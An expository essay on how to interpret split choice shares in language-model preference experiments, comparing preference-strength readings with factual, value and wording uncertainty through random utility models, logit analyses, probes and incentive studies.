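# Uncertainty and Preference Strength in Language Model Choices

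## What might a split choice mean?

A large language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. To learn what a model prefers, researchers usually ask it to choose between two options and repeat the question many times. If it chooses X over Y in 60 of 100 answers, the choice share of X is 0.6. A choice is split when this share is well away from both 0 and 1. A 60/40 split may reflect a weak preference for X, which is how researchers often record it, but it can also occur because the model is unsure of some fact, of what the question means, or of which outcome is better. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the model would do if someone changed the offer or supplied more information.

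### How researchers collect the choices

The usual procedure is forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed models two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probability distribution from which tokens are sampled. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

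The researcher presents each pair twice, once with X as option A and once with X as option B, and averages the two results, because many models lean towards one label. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) offered twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. A model with no label bias would give each letter half the probability. Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put nearly all of it on one letter, and Llama 3.1 8B, the least biased of the twelve, still split about 58 to 42 on average. Averaging over both orders removes a constant lean of this kind, but it can also hide how much a model's choice depends on the order. A model that picks X every time it is listed first and 20% of the time when it is listed second averages 60%.

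For open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from a single run. For closed models, they had to sample answers repeatedly and count them.

In a forced choice, a model can't answer "neither". *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. These two options made up between 48% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. Some of this is unsurprising, since "Depends" is a sensible reply to such a general question. Still, forced choice would have turned every one of those replies into a choice of one value over the other.

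### Utility, belief and expected utility

Decision theory distinguishes how good an outcome is for the chooser from how likely the chooser thinks it is, whereas a choice share reflects both without separating them. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own standards. A belief is the probability the chooser assigns, or acts as if it assigns, to a state of the world. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the chooser's belief that each will occur. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, holds that a chooser ought to take the option with the highest expected utility. The utility gap is the difference in utility or expected utility between two options, and "preference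 strength" from here on means the size of that gap.

Suppose a chooser can spend a health budget on one of two options. Option Y treats a familiar illness and has a guaranteed utility of 50. Option X is a new vaccine with a utility of 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the chooser believes it has a 0.6 probability of working. The expected utility of X is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so the utility gap is 10 in favour of X. The options would tie at a probability of 0.5, so this is the decision threshold. The chooser picks the vaccine if their probability is above it and the treatment if it is below.

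If this chooser follows the theory, it picks X every time. A belief of 60% therefore doesn't produce a choice share of 60% unless something else happens too.

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* points out that the theory's numbers can represent a pattern of choices, and that the theory does not presuppose precise numerical degrees of belief or strengths of desire. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI. It treats a model's belief as a hidden quantity, infers it from some of the model's answers, and checks whether that single number predicts the other answers.

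### Random utility models

Expected utility theory by itself can explain a split only when the options are exactly tied. To connect utilities with choice shares, researchers add noise. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone considered an observer who repeatedly compares the same two things, such as two samples of handwriting, and isn't allowed to call them equal. The observer's impression of each sample varies from one look to the next, and the observer picks whichever seems better at that moment. A random utility model applies this idea to preference. Each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total at the time.

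Mazeika and colleagues use a version in which the random parts follow independent bell curves:

P(X over Y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here P(X over Y) is the probability of choosing X, μx and μy are the average utilities of the two options, and σx and σy are their standard deviations, which measure how widely each utility varies from one occasion to the next. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the fraction of the distribution below a given number. Φ(0) is one half and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, so a 60% share means that the gap between the averages is about a quarter of the combined noise, given by the square root.

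The other common form is the logit:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/β))

P is again the probability of choosing X, "gap" is the utility (or expected utility) of X minus that of Y, exp is the exponential function, and β is a positive number that represents the size of the noise. A gap of zero makes P 50%. A gap of 1 with β at 2.5 makes it about 60%, and so does a gap of 10 with β at 25.

In both formulas, the share of choices from one pair determines only the ratio of the utility gap to the noise. Comparing many options helps, because each option's noise then affects the shares in several pairs. Thurstone calculated that, for the general form of his law, an observer must compare at least five items to produce enough proportions to solve for the unknowns. Even then, the unit of the scale is the noise of one chosen item, so the fitted utilities and the noise can all be scaled up or down together without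 changing the predicted shares.

In a language model, the noise has a partly literal counterpart. Buchanan and Foster show that drawing a token at a given temperature is mathematically the same as adding a random shock, scaled by the temperature, to each token's internal score and taking the highest total. They also estimated that one unit of utility, worth one percentage point of expected return, moves that score by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 1, a one-point difference in expected return therefore leads Gemma to choose the higher-return option about 81% of the time and Llama about 51%. These shares are consistent with either a stronger preference for returns in Gemma or an equally strong preference with less noise in its answers.

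Inferring the direction of a preference from how often each option is chosen also requires an assumption about the shape of the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that, without one, X can be chosen more than half the time even though Y has the higher utility. Suppose X seems better by 1 on 60% of occasions and worse by 2 on the other 40%. The chooser picks X 60% of the time, yet on average Y is better by 0.2. Both formulas rule this out by assuming symmetric noise, but nobody observes the noise directly.

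The formulas also don't specify what the random part is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list errors in perceiving the options, temporary changes of taste, and differences between members of a population as possible sources. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds the case of a chooser who cannot tell two similar utilities apart and picks at random only because an answer is required. That chooser might decline to pick if allowed to.

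### Readings of the 60/40 split

The simplest reading is that the model has a small but definite preference. It might slightly prefer explaining a concept to troubleshooting a printer, with no doubt about what either task involves, and random variation would then lead it to choose the printer four times in ten. Much current work builds this reading into its measures. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out, or at least begin, the one they chose. The paper defines preference strength as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from an even split, so a 60/40 pair contributes 10 percentage points and a 97/3 pair contributes 47.

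Factual uncertainty can produce the same figure even when a great deal is at stake. Smolin and Wilder gave language models the records of real patients and asked whether to test each one for chronic kidney disease. One set of instructions counted a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, which makes testing the better choice when the probability of disease is above one third. In their statistical model, the probability that a language model chooses the test rises with its estimate of the patient's risk and passes one half at that threshold. A patient whose estimated risk is close to one third will therefore get a split answer, because the expected harms of the two mistakes are nearly equal, though both mistakes matter to the chooser.

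A choice can be hard even when the chooser has all the relevant facts. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses a participant in an interview study who had to allocate a kidney either to a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, or to a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. Someone who does not know how to weigh a dependent against ten years of life has value uncertainty, which more medical information would not resolve. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models similar dilemmas and allowed them to flip a coin, which they rarely did. In one variant, the models could answer "I need more information" instead of flipping a coin, but that answer suits a chooser who lacks facts better than one whose values conflict.

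Wording uncertainty is uncertainty about what the question means. One of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used was "You receive $500,000". "You" could mean the AI system, which may have little use for the money, or a person in an imagined scene, to whom it is worth a lot. A model that adopts the second interpretation in six answers out of ten could split 60/40 even if it has a firm preference under each. A 60/40 split can also come from averaging over phrasings that the researcher meant as equivalent, for example if the model chooses an option 90% of the time under two wordings and 30% of the time under two others.

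Indifference means that the two options are exactly equally good, so any small improvement to one settles the choice. Mazeika and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. That is plausible, but exact indifference also implies that the model would choose $3,001 over the car, and steps of thousands of dollars are too coarse to test this. Averaging over both orders turns this pattern into a 50/50 split. An indifferent model can also seem to lean towards one option by chance. If it in effect tosses a fair coin 20 times, X will come up at least 12 times in about a quarter of such runs.

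Response noise is error in answering that leaves the underlying preference unchanged. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) gives each person a fixed value at which they would be indifferent and adds an error to it when they choose. Someone indifferent between a car and $3,000 might choose on one occasion as if the figure were $2,700. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) allow for a cruder kind of noise, because models sometimes decline to choose and state that they are picking at random. In their formula, a fraction α of answers are coin tosses and the rest follow the logit. If α is 0.8, a model that always takes X when it compares the two options would still choose X only 60% of the time, because it picks X in half of the 80% of answers that are coin tosses and in all of the remaining 20%.

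Sampling settings can also shift a split. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, for example, raises a 60% share to 69% without changing the model. Chawla and colleagues also find evidence that some models' answers mix several internally consistent orderings, as if one character gave six answers in ten and another gave the rest.

### Why the difference matters

Wang and colleagues cite AI welfare and trade between people and AI systems as reasons to study what models prefer. For both purposes, it matters how much a model would give up to get X, which a choice share does not measure. We might also expect a preference to affect what a model does outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this by fitting utilities to models' choices, then entering the models in writing competitions where a winning entry would fund either a high-utility or a low-utility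 outcome, to see whether they wrote better for the outcome they preferred.

The vaccine example shows how far the readings can diverge. Consider two choosers who both pick X 60% of the time and follow the logit formula. The first knows all the facts and values X at 51 and Y at 50, with β at 2.5. The second faces the vaccine choice, with an expected gap of 10 and β at 25. Adding a bonus worth 2 to Y lowers the first chooser's share for X to 40%, because the bonus is larger than the gap between the options. The second chooser's share falls only to 58%. Without the bonus, a published trial showing whether the vaccine works would change the second chooser's gap to 50 in one direction or the other, and its share for X to 88% or 12%. The first chooser's share would stay at 60%, because it already knows all the facts.

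Other explanations call for different interventions. If the split comes from ambiguity in the word "you", a clarifying sentence could move the share of X most of the way to 0 or 100%. If the chooser is unsure how to weigh years of life against dependents, argument or further reflection might change its answer, but medical data would not. If 80% of the answers are random, with X and Y equally likely, no bonus on Y can bring the share of X below 40%.

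## What is the best case for reading choice shares as preference strength?

In the larger models, thousands of split choices largely fit on a single scale. We would have little reason to expect this if the splits came only from confusion or careless answering. This fit is the starting point for what we can call the graded reading, on which the options in a 60/40 pair are close in utility and those in a 95/5 pair are far apart.

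### Choices that fit on one scale

Mazeika and colleagues collected forced choices among their 500 outcomes from 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, all from 2024 or earlier. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the comparisons likely to be most informative. They then fitted Thurstone's bell-curve model and tested how well the fitted utilities predicted the models' choices. Accuracy rose steadily with model size.

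The accuracy test reduced each choice share to its majority answer, so a prediction counted as correct even if the fitted utilities implied a 55/45 split for a pair that the model actually split 95/5. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the outcomes have a stable order, but much weaker evidence about how far apart their utilities are.

The result on cycles has a similar limit. A cycle occurs when a model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which no single ranking allows. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% for coin tosses. But the calculation uses sampled preferences, so three 60/40 pairs that all agree with one ranking would still produce a cycle 24% of the time. A rate below 1% must come mostly from triples in which the choices were close to unanimous, so it provides little evidence about the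 split ones.

Larger models were also more decisive: their choice shares lay further from 50%. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. They concede that decisiveness alone leaves it unclear whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements". A model that had memorised an arbitrary answer to every pair would be perfectly decisive. Treating decisiveness as a sign of completeness also doesn't match the paper's own definition, which allows indifference between two outcomes, so a chooser with many exact ties can have complete preferences.

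The paper's best support for the graded reading comes from its test on lotteries, which constrains the distances between utilities as well as their order. Suppose the choice shares yield utilities of 0 for outcome A, 1 for B and 3 for C. If only the order meant anything, an even chance of A or C could fall anywhere between A and C. Expected utility theory puts it at 1.5, above B. If C's fitted utility were 1.5 instead, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the lottery would be at 0.75, below B. When a lottery's fitted utility matches the average of its outcomes' utilities, the scale derived from choice shares therefore agrees with the scale on which the model trades off risks, which the fitting procedure does not guarantee.

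Mazeika and colleagues ran the test on explicit lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and on implicit ones, where the model has to supply the probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the average utility over individual candidates. In both cases the mismatch shrank as models became more capable, though this is a trend rather than an exact fit. A cruder process could also pass part of the test. A model that averaged the appeal of the phrases in a description would handle even odds correctly, so uneven odds are a better test.

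A related experiment used 20 small scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting situations as means to the endings. This pattern disappeared when unrealistic probabilities replaced the realistic ones. We would expect this from a chooser that values some things for their consequences, but it also means that the fitted utility of a starting situation already includes a belief about where it leads.

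### Logits as a utility index

Buchanan and Foster offer a more direct route to preference strength. It starts from logits, the internal scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens. The softmax rule converts them to probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Drawing a token this way amounts to adding random shocks to the scores, so in a random utility model option i has utility uᵢ + τεᵢ, where the independent shocks εᵢ follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). Economists have used this model for human choices since the 1970s, but with people they have to infer the fixed part of utility, uᵢ, from behaviour. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read it directly. At temperature 1, a 60/40 split between "A" and "B" corresponds to a logit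 gap of about 0.41, and a 95/5 split to a gap of about 2.9.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to every token a language model produces. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%. The same formula assigns "Canberra" a utility 0.41 higher than "Sydney", but we wouldn't conclude that the model mildly prefers Canberra. The identity lets us treat logits as utilities in an equation, but we need empirical evidence to tell whether they measure how good an outcome is by the model's own standards.

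Buchanan and Foster recognise this. They separately assume that an option's logit equals its utility times a constant κ, plus a term that is the same for every option on the menu. They also assume that κ, which converts units of utility into logits, stays the same across prompts. The noise parameter β in the previous section's logit formula then equals τ/κ. Knowing the temperature τ therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity between a small utility gap and large noise, because κ is still unknown. They also describe the usual axioms of rational choice as restrictions to test, since the architecture does not guarantee them.

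In their portfolio task, several of these tests supported the graded reading. When one portfolio had more return and less risk than the other, all twelve models gave it the higher probability. As a portfolio gradually improved from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the models' preference switched from the reference to that portfolio. Rankings from separate pairs were consistent in at least 95% of the relevant triples for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%. In the seven open-weight models, a simple utility function that rewards return and penalises risk accounted for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the size of the logit gaps. Within this one task, then, a larger logit gap usually meant a larger difference in what the portfolios offered.

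Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio worse than both of the originals, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. They scored the result on a scale where 1 means no change. Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, enough to turn a 60% share into 96% or 9%. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with 0.920, a factor of less than 1.2. They conclude that the models' ordering of options is relatively stable but the intensity of preference is not, and that the instability becomes visible near indifference. Split choices are the ones near indifference, so this is a serious problem for inferring preference strength from a single split.

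Which model looks more stable also depends on the conversion rate. At the rates given earlier, 1.48 logits per percentage point of return for Gemma and 0.039 for Llama, the useless third portfolio shifted Gemma's valuation by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return and Llama's by about 4.1. This reverses the ranking, though the calculation is rough because the published scores are averages over many menus. Llama's odds look stable largely because its logits barely change with anything in this task.

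Buchanan and Foster deliberately linked logits to utility when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen attitude to risk. For each pair of portfolios, they computed the utility difference and trained the model to produce the matching log odds. Its later choices closely followed the target. For a model trained this way, the graded reading is true by design within the range of the training, but ordinary models had no such target.

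### The same numbers as beliefs

Sun and Zhang (2025) use the same probabilities in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*. They take the probability of each option at the first token that settles which option the model has picked, then rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. They call the result "model belief" because it represents the model's estimate of how likely each possible next token is.

Marketing researchers use language models to simulate shoppers, and they usually record only the brand that the model names. A price cut that raises the probability of choosing Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the most likely answer, but one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 does not. Sun and Zhang prove that, under unbiased sampling, the average of model belief over many runs equals the long-run choice share, and that this average stabilizes in fewer runs than the share of recorded choices. In their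 study of simulated demand, using model belief took about a twentieth of the computation.

They compare the relation between model belief and model choice to the relation between preference intensity and observed choice, so their own account describes belief and preference in similar terms. But they also suggest that the probability could represent the brand's perceived market share. On that interpretation, 0.6 for Pampers is roughly an estimate that six buyers in ten choose Pampers, and it doesn't reflect any preference of the model's. On Buchanan and Foster's interpretation, the same 0.6 is a utility gap of 0.41 logits. Each number can be calculated from the other, so analysing the token distribution alone cannot support one interpretation over the other. Giving the model news about sales figures might help distinguish them, since the news should change an estimate of market share without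 changing the quality of the nappies.

Both names are approximate. The probability of a next token is a belief in the decision-theoretic sense only if the token describes a state of the world, as "Canberra" does.

Sun and Zhang's definition also shows a problem with using logits to measure preference strength when models reason before answering. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning, reaches X in six runs out of ten and Y in the other four, and by the end of each run gives its conclusion a probability of 99%. The choice share is close to 60%, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.41. But the gap at the deciding token is about 4.6 in favor of X or Y in every run, because the split arose earlier, in the reasoning. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by using models that don't reason first and requiring a single-token answer, so their measure does not apply directly to the many current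 models that reason before deciding.

### Predicting more than further choices

A utility scale fitted to choices should predict other choices of the same kind. The graded reading becomes more interesting if the scale also predicts a different kind of behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues took a small step towards testing this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance with many paintings available, although the models were still stating choices.

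*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities for seven more recent models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%, so the orderly choices that Mazeika and colleagues found in older models also appear in newer ones.

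For the competitions, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. Entries came in pairs that differed only in the outcome a sponsor would fund if the entry won. One outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided.

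If the preferred outcomes had worked as incentives, entries written for them should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons after weighting and the removal of ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The win rate also did not rise with the size of the fitted utility gap, which matters even more for the graded reading. An offer to save 1,000 people produced no better work than a contest with no stated outcome.

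The researchers had good answers to the obvious doubts about a null result. Telling a model to make its greatest effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, with reliable gains in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect it. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. The models also weren't ignoring the sponsor's outcome altogether, since entries written to fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason first made no difference when the researchers tried it on the essays.

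This is strong evidence against the version of the graded reading in which a utility gap measures how hard a model will work for an outcome. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the gap measures how the model ranks outcomes when asked to rank them. A professional translator may care far more about pandas than cockroaches and still translate equally well for a charity that protects either. Post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model into a helpful assistant, might have a similar effect by teaching the model to match its effort to the instructions, regardless of who benefits. We can't tell from the experiment whether that happened or whether the model had no motivation to begin with.

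Other behaviour does follow the fitted scale. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, the models advised a user deciding where to donate. The rank correlations between the models' preferences and their advice were between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is not very surprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions. When the models had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. A defender of the graded reading can point to these amounts as a response that comes in degrees. But a rank correlation measures only whether preferred recipients got more, not whether twice the utility gap went with twice the difference in money.

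Refusals are better evidence, because the models weren't told to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer about each pair. All five models refused more often when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Each recipient's fitted score independently predicted the number of attempts. On a reading-comprehension test where correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no relationship. Slama and colleagues detected no effect on longer tasks that required the model to act as an agent. The scale therefore predicts what models recommend and what they decline to discuss, but not how well they do a job, which fits the competition results fairly well.

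*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation for individual tasks and, in separate sessions, choose between two tasks and carry out the chosen one. When a model chose the same task in both of two repetitions, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When its choice changed between repetitions, the ratings did not differ significantly. We would expect this pattern if choice shares reflect preference strength, and it appears in ratings that played no part in the choices.

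However, two repetitions are too few to reliably separate split pairs from consistent ones. A model with a true 60/40 split would give the same answer twice 52% of the time, so many split pairs must have ended up in the consistent group. Similar ratings also show only that the two tasks came out about equal overall. A model with conflicting reasons for and against each task could give the same ratings as one that found both mildly pleasant.

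### Estimating preference and error together

Defenders of the graded reading need not treat every inconsistent answer as information about preference. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate what a model values and how reliably it acts on those values at the same time. Their utility function adds up money for the model and its partner, the inequality between the two, and the effect on the environment, each with its own weight. For a single decision with n options, the probability of choosing option a is:

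P(a) = (1 − ε) · exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′)) + ε/n

U(a) is the utility of option a, and the sum runs over all options a′. The precision λ determines how closely choices follow utility. The lapse rate ε is the fraction of choices made at random, like α in Chawla and colleagues' formula.

Low precision and lapses affect choices differently when the utility gap is large. If λ times the gap is 5, the better option gets 99% of the choices without lapses. With a lapse rate of 0.2, it gets 89%, and it can't exceed 90% however large the gap becomes. Low precision produces errors mainly between options of similar value. A single 60/40 split could result from either low precision or lapses, but choices that include some very unequal pairs can help distinguish them.

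For games with several rounds, Abels and colleagues add parameters for repeating the previous move, discounting later rewards and planning only one step ahead. Without these parameters, a language model that contributes little to a common fund because it fails to look ahead would appear not to care about its partner.

The method recovers relative preference strength, such as how much weight a model gives the environment compared with money, but not absolute strength. As in other random utility models, the overall scale is arbitrary, so the method fixes the total size of the weights for money, inequality and the environment at 1. For many purposes relative strength is what we want to know, and it is more than a single choice share provides.

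They applied the method to three models in three games about shared resources and to 15 sets of one-off choices adapted mainly from experiments with people. In the one-off choices, models with no special instructions gave their partner's money about the same weight as their own. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's money fell close to zero, and the weight on the environment fell too. Limited planning can't fully account for this, because the one-off estimates predicted less money for the model than it got even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

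Estimates from one game did better at predicting another. Abels and colleagues also gave the models 23 sets of instructions specifying what to value. They compared predictions transferred from another game with predictions that assumed a player pursued the instructed values without error. The transferred predictions were usually at least as accurate, even though they made no use of the instructions. So the fitted quantities reflect something that persists across situations, though apparently not what the questionnaires measure.

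The researchers caution that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making". The starting assumptions favour consistent, far-sighted choice, so the method attributes behaviour to error only when the data support that explanation. The method also depends on knowing what the model believes. The partner in each game followed a fixed rule that the prompt disclosed, and the researchers assumed that the model used that rule to predict what would happen. If the model doubted or misunderstood the rule, the estimates could wrongly show a difference in values.

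### What defenders can still claim

Preferred outcomes did not improve writing, which leaves open whether anything inside a model corresponds to the fitted scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) both predicted utilities from internal activity and changed that activity. They fitted utilities to choices among 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of internal activations, to predict them. On tasks not used to train the probe, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe trained on another system's encoding of the task text did worse, so the topic of a task does not fully explain the result.

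In Gemma, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they went from a small push against a task to a small push in its favour, its choice share rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is close to what we would expect under a random utility model if the direction carried utility. It is probably the best reply to the suggestion that the fitted numbers merely summarise a list of answers, because a quantity that varies by degrees controls the choice.

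Gilg and colleagues also instructed the models to play different characters, and the preferences changed with the character. An "evil" persona's utilities were slightly negatively correlated with the default assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant still predicted them to a modest degree, and steering along the probe's direction shifted the choices of all six personas tested. The models seem to use part of the same mechanism to evaluate options for different characters. A choice share would then measure how strongly the current character favours an option, which is a narrower claim than many readers understand by "the model's values".

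The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that it has found a general sense of good and bad. It could equally mean that the quantity behind these choices combines what a model takes to be true with what it favours. Choice shares could still be read as preference strength in that case, provided "strength" means the strength of an overall evaluation that already includes the model's beliefs.

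## Why can different beliefs and values produce the same split?

An overall evaluation combines how much a chooser cares about an outcome with how likely they think it is, so different combinations can give the same choice share. Suppose three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, each have to fund either clinic X or clinic Y, and all three follow the logit formula.

Ann knows that X is better by 1 unit of utility. Her noise parameter β is 2.47, so she chooses X with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/2.47)), which is 60%.

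Ben's β is also 2.47, but he thinks the new treatment at X has only a 0.55 probability of working. X is better by 10 if the treatment works and worse by 10 if it fails. His expected gap is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1, so he also chooses X 60% of the time.

Cal knows that the treatment works and values X at 10 more than Y, but his answers are much noisier (β = 24.7). Since 10/24.7 equals 1/2.47, his share is also 60%.

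Then a trial shows that the treatment works. Ben's gap rises to 10 and his share for X rises to 98%. Ann and Cal learn nothing new and stay at 60%. Before the trial, a bonus of 2 units on Y would have reversed Ann's and Ben's small gaps but not Cal's, as in the vaccine example.

| | X compared with Y | β | Share of X | After news that the treatment works | With a bonus of 2 on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
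| Ann | better by 1 | 2.47 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Ben | better by 10 (probability 0.55) or worse by 10 (0.45) | 2.47 | 60% | 98% | 40% |
| Cal | better by 10 | 24.7 | 60% | 60% | 58% |

Only Ann has the weak preference that a 60/40 split seems to show. Ben would give up something to see the trial result before choosing. Ignoring noise, he gains 1 over Y on average by funding X now. If he saw the result first, he would gain 10 with probability 0.55 and otherwise fund Y, for an average gain of 5.5, so the trial is worth up to 4.5 units to him and nothing to Ann or Cal. A researcher could run a similar test on a language model by letting it accept a penalty to look something up before it answers.

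The expected gap doesn't determine Ben's belief either. A belief of 0.7 would also give a gap of 1 if X were better by 10 when the treatment works and worse by 20 when it fails. This is a mild form of the problem decision theorists call state-dependent utility.

Ben's numbers can also describe value uncertainty. Suppose he has to allocate the kidney from the interview study described earlier, and he has all the medical facts. Option X is the patient with a dependent, and option Y is the patient who would live longer. Ben gives a probability of 0.55 to the view that the dependent matters enough to make X better by 10, and 0.45 to the view that the extra years make Y better by 10. The expected gap is again 1 and the choice share is again 60%, but raising the share to 98% would now take a convincing argument about dependents rather than a medical trial. The choice share therefore doesn't show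 whether Ben is unsure about medicine or about ethics. The calculation makes the large assumption that 10 units on one view are worth the same as 10 on the other.

### How uncertainty turns into a split

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain why Ben's answers vary, since a strict expected-utility maximiser with his belief would fund X every time, like the chooser in the vaccine example. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) studies a maximiser who receives a signal about the options and updates their beliefs before choosing. Except when options tie, this chooser's answers vary only if the signals vary. So something else must turn uncertainty into varying answers, and there are at least three ways this could happen.

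In the table, uncertainty shrinks the expected gap between Ben's options until ordinary noise can change his choice. Near the decision threshold, the share of the time he chooses X changes faster than his belief does. He chooses X 50% of the time at a belief of 0.5, 60% at 0.55, 83% at 0.7, and 96% at 0.9. As with the kidney-disease tests, only beliefs close to the threshold produce a split. How close they must be depends on the noise. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker language models respond loosely to their inferred beliefs, while stronger ones come nearer to switching sharply at a threshold. If uncertainty worked only in this way, we would expect stronger models to give fewer split answers.

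A model may also reach different beliefs in separate runs. If it reasons before answering, it may think of different considerations each time, and Smolin and Wilder traced about half the variation in models' stated probabilities to differences of this kind. Suppose Ben's beliefs roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and he always takes the better bet. His belief exceeds 0.5 on 60% of occasions, so he funds X 60% of the time, and β plays no part in the split.

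A chooser might also answer in proportion to their belief, which psychologists call probability matching. People often do this. Someone who gives X a 0.6 probability of being the better option picks it 60% of the time. This is a poor way to choose because, when the stakes are symmetric, always picking X is right 60% of the time, while matching is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

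We have some reason to expect matching from a language model, because its first stage of training teaches it to predict text, and a good predictor gives each continuation the correct probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each of a large set of factual and mathematical questions and grouped the answers by meaning. In base models, which have had only this first stage of training, the share of the most common answer was close to the chance that it was right, so when 70% of a model's answers agreed, they were correct about 70% of the time.

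They argue that a model whose answers agreed 70% of the time but were right only 60% of the time could lower its training loss with a simple adjustment, which training should already have made. The adjustment requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes that hard, and calibration broke down when base models reasoned before answering. It also broke down in models that developers had further trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, which isn't surprising because a reward for correct answers favours always giving the most likely one.

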